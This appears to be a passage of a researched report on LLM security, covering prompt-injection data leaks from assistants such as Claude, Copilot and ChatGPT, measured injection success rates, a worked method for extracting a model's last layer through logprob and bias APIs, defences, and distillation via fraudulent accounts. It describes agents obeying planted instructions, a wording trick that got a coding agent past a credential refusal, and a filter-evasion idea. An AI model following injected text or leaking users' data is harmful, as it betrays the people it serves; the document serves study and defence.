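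Each choice among 26 equally likely links reveals one letter, or about 4.7 bits of information (log₂ 26), so a ten-letter name takes ten page loads. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

A gap in the approval rules of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let the agent email its own user without asking permission. These emails could contain images from outside servers, so opening one could leak data even though it was sent only to the data's owner. The data at risk included OneDrive links that let anyone who has them download the files. Willison wrote about this in May 2026 and doesn't mention a fix.

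A flaw in how ChatGPT previewed HTML let crafted content bypass Lockdown Mode, a setting designed to block routes for data to leave, and send out chat data. OpenAI has patched the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

Published cases probably make routes for getting data out look easier to find than they are. A researcher who misleads a model but can't get data out has no leak to report, so most failures go unpublished.

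### What a success rate measures

A published leak proves that an attack worked at least once. To learn how often it works, someone has to repeat it and count the failures too.

In a study published in May 2026, Yang and colleagues tested a chatbot based on ChatGPT 5.3. They asked it in Korean to summarise a web page they controlled, and counted how often it carried out an instruction planted in the page. They compared two ways of writing that instruction. One, "fake completion", which Willison described in 2022, makes the user's task look finished so that the model moves on to the attacker's. It succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts, or about 3%.

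The researchers' own technique, "exemplification", presents the user's request and the start of the page as an example for the model to imitate, so that the attacker's task looks like the next one in the series. The technique succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (about 72%).

This gap is too large to be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 1% to 7% for fake completion and 65% to 78% for exemplification. But the researchers changed only a small part of the web address between attempts, so the intervals apply only to these prompts on one chatbot. Other injections could succeed much more or less often. The attacker also had to predict what the user would ask, which is easy for "summarise this page" and harder for most other requests.

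The team tested the whole chain, including the jailbreak and the invented birthday, on the older ChatGPT 5.2 and reported it as a demonstration without a success rate, so 72% is not the rate at which data leaked. The server log shows that the chatbot fetched the malicious page, then the jailbreak, then the address containing the birthday, all within five seconds. A user would have had almost no time to notice and stop the attack.

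The measured success rate depends heavily on which attacks are tested. If the team had tested only fake completion, the chatbot would have appeared to resist 97% of injections. Tests that replay a fixed set of known attacks make it easy to compare models, but a model can do well on them and still fail against an attack they don't include.

In an adaptive test, the attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt. Antipov reports that Cato's team worked this way on ReLeak, directing AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. Adaptive tests are harder to compare, because a model's score depends partly on the attacker's skill and persistence. Based on a study of 14 models, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method that still isolates one variable at a time.

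Models often refuse to steal credentials, but changing one word is sometimes enough to get around the refusal. In 2025 Zenity Labs tried to get a coding agent in the program Cursor to steal a login token from a developer's files. The text it planted called the token an "apple" and described what it looked like. The agent followed the instruction at least some of the time. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to tools that access trusted content, as Willison recounts.

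An average over many wordings can hide this variation. A real attacker would keep using whichever wording worked best.

The number of attempts matters as well, and failed ones often cost attackers very little, as with the planted lead in SalesBleed.

All 720 attempts against Claude Code in July 2026 failed, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.4% per attempt for attacks of the kind tested. That is far below 72%, but the two figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the products, because the tests used different attacks and tasks.

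### Evidence of real attacks

Cato's researchers developed the ReLeak attacks and reported them to Microsoft. When they published on 3 December, they knew of no real attacks or affected customers. Some coverage nevertheless made ReLeak sound like a crime in progress. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

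Faisal opens by saying that, according to Microsoft, no customers were affected. The rest of the article supports only the narrower claim that Cato knows of no affected customers. Cato could have missed some, because it could not see everything that happened on Microsoft's servers. Customers would have struggled to check for themselves, since Microsoft's servers contacted the attacker in the Bing and file attacks.

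Google's count of malicious prompt injections on web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The count measures only attempts, not how many agents read those pages or obeyed the injected instructions.

A scan of the web can also miss deliberately hidden injections. Paul's site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so an ordinary scanner would have found nothing suspicious. A scan of public pages would have caught none of the four leaks in the table, which began with emails, a link and a sales form.

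## How an API's answers can reveal a model's parameters

Model extraction harms a model's owner, whereas prompt injection mostly harms its users. An ordinary customer can carry out extraction using only requests that the API permits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used such requests to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper came out in March 2024, so the original attack no longer works, but it is still the clearest example of an API feature making extraction cheap.

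### Many scores from a few numbers

Before choosing its next token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model does not work out 100,000 separate scores. Its earlier layers reduce the prompt to a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and its last layer multiplies that list by a fixed matrix W:

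z = Wh

Here z is the list of scores. W has one row for each token and one column for each number in h. The length of h is the model's width, d. Meta's LLaMA models had widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Suppose an attacker can see all the scores. The attacker sends many different prompts and puts the resulting lists of scores side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is W times a hidden vector that the attacker can't see, so Q = WH, where the columns of H are those hidden vectors.

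The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Every column of Q is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so the rank of Q can't exceed d, no matter how many prompts the attacker sends. With slightly more than d varied prompts, the rank will almost always reach d, so the attacker can find the model's width by computing the rank.

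A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows how this works. Its hidden vectors for three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| E | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The attacker sees only the scores. The third column is the second minus the first, so the score matrix has rank two, and its rank would still be two after a hundred prompts.

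Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore factors Q into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The numbers on the diagonal of Σ, called singular values, measure how far the columns spread in each of several perpendicular directions. For the toy scores, they are about 10.9, 3.9 and 0. With rounding errors, the last would be tiny instead of zero, and the attacker would look for the sharpest drop between consecutive values.

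Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose widths are public. For five of them, the estimated width was right or off by one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model barely uses the other 11 directions.

The same decomposition gives the attacker a transformed copy of the layer's weight matrix W. The first d columns of UΣ equal WG, where G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix. In the toy case, the scores for the first two prompts are already such a copy. Row C of W is the sum of rows A and B, so C's scores are the sums of A's and B's scores (3 = 1 + 2 and 4 = 3 + 1). The attacker learns every linear relation between the tokens' rows, but not the original numbers in W.

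More queries can't reveal the last layer's weight matrix, W, exactly. A model with WG as its last layer and G⁻¹h as its hidden vector, where G is an invertible matrix, would give exactly the same scores. Carlini and colleagues prove that this limit applies to standard transformers, the design behind most large language models.

### Getting the scores out of an API

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned the scores for all tokens. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also let callers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the scores of up to 300 tokens. Developers use log probabilities to judge how confident a model is, and they use the bias to block unwanted words or control the form of an answer.

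A token's log probability is its score minus a quantity that depends on all the scores:

yᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The attacker first finds the most likely token, r. Adding a large bias B to four other tokens pushes them into the top five alongside r. The bias changes the last term of the formula, but that term is the same for all five tokens, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log probability from another:

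zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

In the toy model, prompt 1 gives D the highest score, 4, and E the lowest, −1. Suppose the API returns log probabilities for only the top two tokens. Adding a bias of 10 to E raises its score to 9, and the API returns about −0.01 for E and −5.01 for D. E's value is 5 higher than D's, and subtracting the bias gives −5, the true difference between E's score and D's.

The attacker learns only these gaps between scores, not their absolute level. The gaps are enough, because subtracting each column's average removes the level and keeps the rank at or below d.

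Each query reveals four new scores, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Recovering the whole layer of a model with a width of 4,096 takes at least that many prompts, or about 102 million queries. Finding only the width takes far fewer, about 4,096 × 4,096 ÷ 4, or 4.2 million, because the scores for any set of slightly more than 4,096 tokens are enough. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number further by using the bias to make the model repeat one token, then reading four scores at each repetition.

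Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same leak, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. OpenAI's API complicated the extraction by sometimes giving slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. They used the gap between two unbiased tokens to work out which copy had answered. They estimated that with four copies, extracting the layer from a model like GPT-3.5-turbo would cost $2,724 instead of $512.

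Tighter limits on these features might not have stopped the attack, which still works if the API returns only the top token's log probability and allows no bias other than −1. Lowering another token's score makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase reveals how likely the other token was.

An attacker who can set token biases can work out the gaps between tokens' scores even without seeing log probabilities. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the smallest bias that works equals the gap between that token's score and the highest score. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as the attack that uses five log probabilities.

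### What the attack recovered

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to test five of its models and confirmed that the widths they found were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
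| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, leaving out the other three models to keep their weights secure. They checked the results against the real weights, which let them work out G, and found a typical error below 0.0007. The paper's summary estimates a cost of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but this applies to the "instruct" version. The estimate for the chat version was four times higher.

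OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, published a guess of 4,096 for one version. Its singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which suggested a larger width, but designers usually choose powers of two, and a few hundred corrupted answers would have made the model look wider than it was. Outsiders can't check the guess without OpenAI's figure.

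Recovering W gives an attacker only a small part of the model. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, W contains about 410 million numbers, or about 6% of the roughly 7 billion parameters that a model of that width typically has. The attacker can't answer prompts with W alone, because the missing layers turn a prompt into a hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, though the width gives competitors a rough idea of a model's total size.

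The attack can't extend directly to earlier layers because it relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and those layers include non-linear operations.

An attacker could in principle learn more about the last layer. Just before that layer, most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length, which puts all the hidden vectors on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid in d dimensions. An attacker who fits an ellipsoid to the scores could narrow G from any invertible matrix to little more than a rotation.

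Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) did this for a model with 1 million parameters in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. The method needs roughly d² outputs instead of d, and they estimated that collecting these would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The computing time grows as d⁶. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years.

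The stolen layer may be more useful for reducing the number of queries that other attacks need. Every new list of scores is a mixture of any d independent lists, so an attacker who has d such lists can work out a whole new list from about d of its scores. In a 2024 example from Finlayson and colleagues, this cut the queries needed for a full list from 20,000 to 800. One person can collect the d lists and share them with others. Full lists help with distillation and with recovering hidden prompts.

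In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recovered hidden prompts from the probabilities a model gives over several tokens. Each set of probabilities depends on only d numbers, so the researchers could compress it without loss and use more of the output. If a system prompt contains private information, an attacker can steal it from token probabilities without injecting any instructions.

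### How providers changed their APIs

The researchers thought of the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs, according to their blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They notified the companies in December. After the standard 90 days, Google limited queries that combine log probabilities with a bias, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. These limits made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered a bias setting, so its models were not vulnerable.

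In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full scores from an API that had no bias setting. Removing the setting would therefore have been a more complete fix, but developers would have lost a useful tool.

Providers have since restricted their APIs. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log probabilities, and only for a few models. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) that major models no longer accept the specific queries used in the 2024 attack.

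OpenAI's API normally doesn't return log probabilities for models that write a reasoning trace. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did return them with reasoning switched off, though some requests for more than one candidate per token failed with a server error. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, callers can't switch reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the usual restriction on log probabilities applies to these two models, the API returns none for them.

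Some models accept a bias but don't return log probabilities. In the discussion *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one developer found that gpt-5-chat-latest behaves this way. The slower search that uses only the bias might still work on such a model, though nobody in the discussion tried it.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, lists both settings as ignored. According to a reply on Google's forum, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface does not support log probabilities. The reply does not cover Google's own interface.

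### Rankings and noise

Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens, which would keep some of its uses and still block their attack. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) points out that this defence still lets a caller rank every token without seeing any probabilities. If the caller bans the model's first choice, the API returns the second. Banning that one too produces the third, and so on through all the tokens.

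Rankings contain less information than scores, but they still depend on W. If two tokens have similar rows in W, their scores and ranks rise and fall together from one prompt to the next. The researchers replaced the scores in Q with ranks and ran the same decomposition on Pythia 70M, a small open model with a width of 512. The singular values dropped sharply after the 512th, and the method recovered an approximate copy of the layer.

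Collecting this data by banning tokens would be very slow. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so each full ranking takes about 50,000 queries. One of the tests used 65,536 rankings, which would take about 3.3 billion queries. If the API also limited the ban list to 300 tokens, as OpenAI's bias setting did in 2024, a caller could see only the top 301 tokens in each ranking.

For Pythia, the recovered layer matched the real one less closely than a sister model's layer did until the rankings included roughly 16,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that providers return no more than the top d tokens, which would reveal the width but protect the weights.

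Another defence is to add noise to the scores, but Boyle and colleagues found that several obvious versions fail. If the noise is the same for every prompt, it barely changes the rank. If it changes randomly with each query, an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly and average the answers. In their tests, this defence began to weaken at around 40 repeats.

They also tried sorting the noise to match the order of the scores, so that the highest-scoring tokens would stay on top. This failed for much the same reason that rankings leak. When they ran the decomposition on the sorted noise alone, it still revealed the width of Mistral-7B, an open model.

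The version that worked generates the noise from the hidden vector and a secret key. The noise changes with the prompt but stays the same when a prompt is repeated, so an attacker can't average it out by repeating the prompt. Before adding the noise, the system reshapes the scores to keep their order and make the noise less likely to change which token ranks first. With normally distributed noise, this defense withstood every attack the researchers tried and kept output quality high.

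The low-rank structure that these attacks exploit also extends beyond the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices with one row for each opening text and columns for the scores after different continuations. Low-rank matrices approximated these well in a wide range of open models. The last layer's limited width does not explain this, since it restricts only the scores for a single token.

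The researchers could write one prompt as a mixture of unrelated prompts, including nonsense, and use the model's answers to the unrelated prompts to generate a coherent continuation of the first. An attacker might be able to use this method to get an answer to a forbidden prompt without sending it, and so get past a filter that checks prompts. The paper also gives an efficient theoretical algorithm for learning an idealised kind of model from its scores, but the researchers did not use it to copy a commercial model.

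### The case for keeping these features

Customers can use the same numbers to check whether a provider has changed the model behind an API without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token of output and compares the average log probabilities over time. The test can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and it costs a thousandth as much as existing methods.

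Full lists of scores can show what kind of change a provider has made to its model. Finlayson and colleagues explained in 2024 that if the scores change but still fit the same last layer, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If they no longer fit, the last layer has changed too. The same check could expose a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly.

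The ellipse could help settle disputes about which model produced an output. Anyone who has carried out the 2024 attack can invent scores that fit a model's last layer, but no known practical method produces scores that also lie on a large model's ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law requiring providers to give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the scores lie on the ellipse. This check would not work if the provider added noise to the scores.

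Investigators could also use rankings to look into a suspected theft. If someone posts files that supposedly contain a secret model's weights, investigators can test whether those weights could have produced the rankings from the real API.

In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, because knowing a model's width does not let a competitor rebuild it. That judgment looks reasonable for the theft of a single layer but weaker for the theft of hidden prompts, which may harm someone other than the provider.

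Providers can limit what their APIs reveal without withholding everything. The single-token test needs no bias setting, so it can still work if a provider bans combining the two features. The more detailed checks need far more data than current APIs offer. Finlayson and colleagues needed a ranking of the top 2,481 tokens to distinguish Olmo 3 8B, an open model, from a version of it with further training. The forum's tests of GPT-5.4 requested at most the top 20.

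## How fraudulent accounts are used to copy a model's abilities

Limiting the token probabilities an API returns makes it harder to recover a model's parameters, but a rival can still copy much of the model's behaviour from the text of its answers. Each request can look like an ordinary customer's. The provider often doesn't know who is behind each account, so it may not notice that one competitor is using thousands of them.

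An ordinary API doesn't allow distillation in its original sense. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to possible next tokens. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the modern version is really training on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. The rival collects prompts x and answers y, then adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible across the whole collection:

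loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The training data contains only the tokens the teacher produced, not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives. The student therefore learns less from each answer, which is one reason distillers want so many.

### From a blocked customer to a training set

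Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers can buy them from a proxy service, a reseller that holds accounts with American AI companies and passes requests along. People in this grey market call these services "transfer stations".

According to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. In its February disclosure, Anthropic wrote that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and startups.

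Next, the reseller spreads the requests across these accounts and across cloud companies that also sell access to Claude. Anthropic calls this a "hydra cluster" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Spreading requests across many accounts makes each one look ordinary. In one campaign, a network of 5,380 accounts passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The largest campaign was less discreet. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from a little over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

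The prompts can also look like ones a legitimate user might write. Anthropic gives an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, so a provider that checks accounts one at a time will probably miss the pattern.

The laboratory then saves Claude's answers and trains its own model on them, or uses Claude less directly. It can ask Claude to grade its model's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts. It can also have Claude write the tasks for that training. In those cases, the laboratory's model may never be trained on an answer that Claude wrote.

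### Three campaigns, then seven

In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three campaigns focused on coding, reasoning and tool use.

DeepSeek made the fewest requests, but they were the most unusual. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which produces step-by-step training data. Others asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, so that they would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

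Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. A customer can usually switch models just by changing the model's name in each request, so a distiller can start copying a new model almost as soon as it comes out.

The copying continued after the bans. In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories, and its count of Alibaba's exchanges had passed 151 million.

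| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
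| SenseTime | None | No count |

The periods in the table differ, so it is a poor guide to which laboratory copied the most. Anthropic also doesn't explain how much of Alibaba's increase came from new traffic and how much from linking more accounts to the company.

When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that rival laboratories were buying from the same resellers.

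### Other people's conversations

A laboratory can obtain Claude's answers without writing any prompts. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them, and SenseTime bought transcripts of this kind, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the service's purpose was to collect training data.

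Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as their own models' output, and kept exchanges for training. The network of 5,380 accounts carried Moonshot's share of this traffic. Real customers ask varied questions about real work, so their requests are useful for training and hard to tell from normal use.

Those customers' secrets went to Anthropic along with their requests. One person, whom Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, loaded surveillance footage of a single target into what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model. DeepSeek forwarded requests that included working credentials for a Russian government database. In these cases, an attempt to copy one company's model leaked the private data of another company's users without any prompt injection.

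### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

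The agencies describe much of the same method as Anthropic but add some details. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which cost less than paying for each request. Their software switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The companies also tested the quality of the answers to find out whether a provider had begun to alter them as a defence.

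According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to use prompt injections to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. The agencies don't say whether this worked. The injections came from MiniMax, the user, whereas in EchoLeak an outsider planted the text in an email. One possible motive is that a model trained on Claude's answers may start to call itself Claude, which would reveal where its training data came from.

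The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve came out later, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Three of them (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August or September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

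DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant these later versions. If so, much of the list is possible, but it provides little information about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

The mismatch also weakens the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, and most of the listed models could not have supplied data for that model. DeepSeek might still have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which were already available.

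The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but distilling that model would not require a fraudulent account because OpenAI released its weights for anyone to download and use. The agencies also write that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Anthropic reports that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to its Opus models. Both could be true, since the forwarded requests were only part of Moonshot's traffic.

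### What the attribution rests on

Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to specific laboratories "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Some other companies had seen the same actors on their systems. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and Anthropic used metadata to identify individual researchers there. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

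Metadata that names an employee is strong evidence of who sent a request. The rapid move to a new Claude model is weaker evidence on its own, because an honest reseller's customers would also want to try a new release. It is more persuasive alongside highly repetitive prompts and a matching product schedule.

Even if Anthropic has identified the right culprit, its counts could be wrong. If a reseller mixes several laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, Anthropic has to decide which exchanges came from whom, and it has not published its error rate.

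Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's claims about the distillation campaigns. Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing to make the evidence available, but it described the types of evidence without releasing the records. In September it published domain names and a network address for a group of fake dating apps, but nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic has good reasons for caution, since the records could expose customers and show distillers how to avoid detection. But it competes with the companies it accuses, so readers have reason to want evidence they can check.

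The advisory doesn't fill this gap, because its profiles of DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills each company copied without explaining how the agencies know. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, which provides some support from outside Anthropic.

An earlier accusation ran into the same difficulty. In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Within a day, AI researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Those innovations don't rule out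 distillation, because a laboratory can design a new model and also train it on another model's answers.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after it came out. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The spokesperson did not address the specific claims about fake accounts and forwarded requests. Alibaba had not answered Global Times' questions about Anthropic's June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

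### Theft, breach of contract or common practice

The legal position on distillation is less simple than Kratsios suggests by calling it stealing. Someone who breaks a provider's terms of use has ordinarily breached a contract. The provider still has its model and may have received payment for every answer. Copyright offers the provider little help, because US law generally doesn't protect machine-written text with no human author. US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation either, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

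Paying with a stolen card or using a company's stolen API key is a crime whatever the buyer does with the model's answers, and the direct victims are the cardholder and the company. Customers whose conversations a reseller secretly sold also have a complaint that doesn't depend on Anthropic's rights. The case for calling the copying itself theft is probably strongest when a distiller extracts reasoning traces, because the provider keeps these secret and never offered to sell them.

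Lambert argues that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training method with abuse of an API, such as jailbreaking or lying about one's identity. According to a summary of *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert worries that this confusion is shaping bills in Congress and could harm American companies that build on Chinese models. Anthropic does distinguish between the two and calls distillation legitimate when the model's owner has authorised it, but its critics dispute that the owner's permission should be the deciding factor.

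Many of those critics accuse American laboratories of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Fortune (2026) points to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. The judge in that case ruled in 2025 that training on books could be lawful, but that this did not excuse downloading pirated copies. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could object to fraudulent accounts, but it would have a weaker case for objecting to others learning from Claude's answers.

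In July 2026 Beijing in turn accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The two cases are equivalent only if the models' owners set similar terms, and a company that releases its model under an open licence may have permitted the kind of training that Anthropic forbids.

Enforcement has also been uneven. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that in 2022 and 2023, American academics and open-model builders worried about the same ban on training competing models. The worry faded in 2024, and no provider had taken action against the smaller builders. This makes it harder to argue that a breach is theft only when the distiller is Chinese, though it doesn't make the ban invalid.

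### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests shows only how much data a company collected, not how much worse its models would have been without it.

Lambert roughly estimated from the February figures that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. MiniMax collected most of them. Olmo 3's dataset for fine-tuning on example answers had about 20 billion tokens, so this was enough to improve a model noticeably. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, and did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities.

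Later counts have made part of that judgment out of date. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July are about 80 times its February total. If Lambert's assumption about length is right, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. The amount of useful training data is smaller than those totals, though. Many of DeepSeek's exchanges may have been requests it forwarded from customers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

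More data from a stronger model doesn't always improve the student model trained on it. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, and that working out how to use those answers is a research problem in itself.

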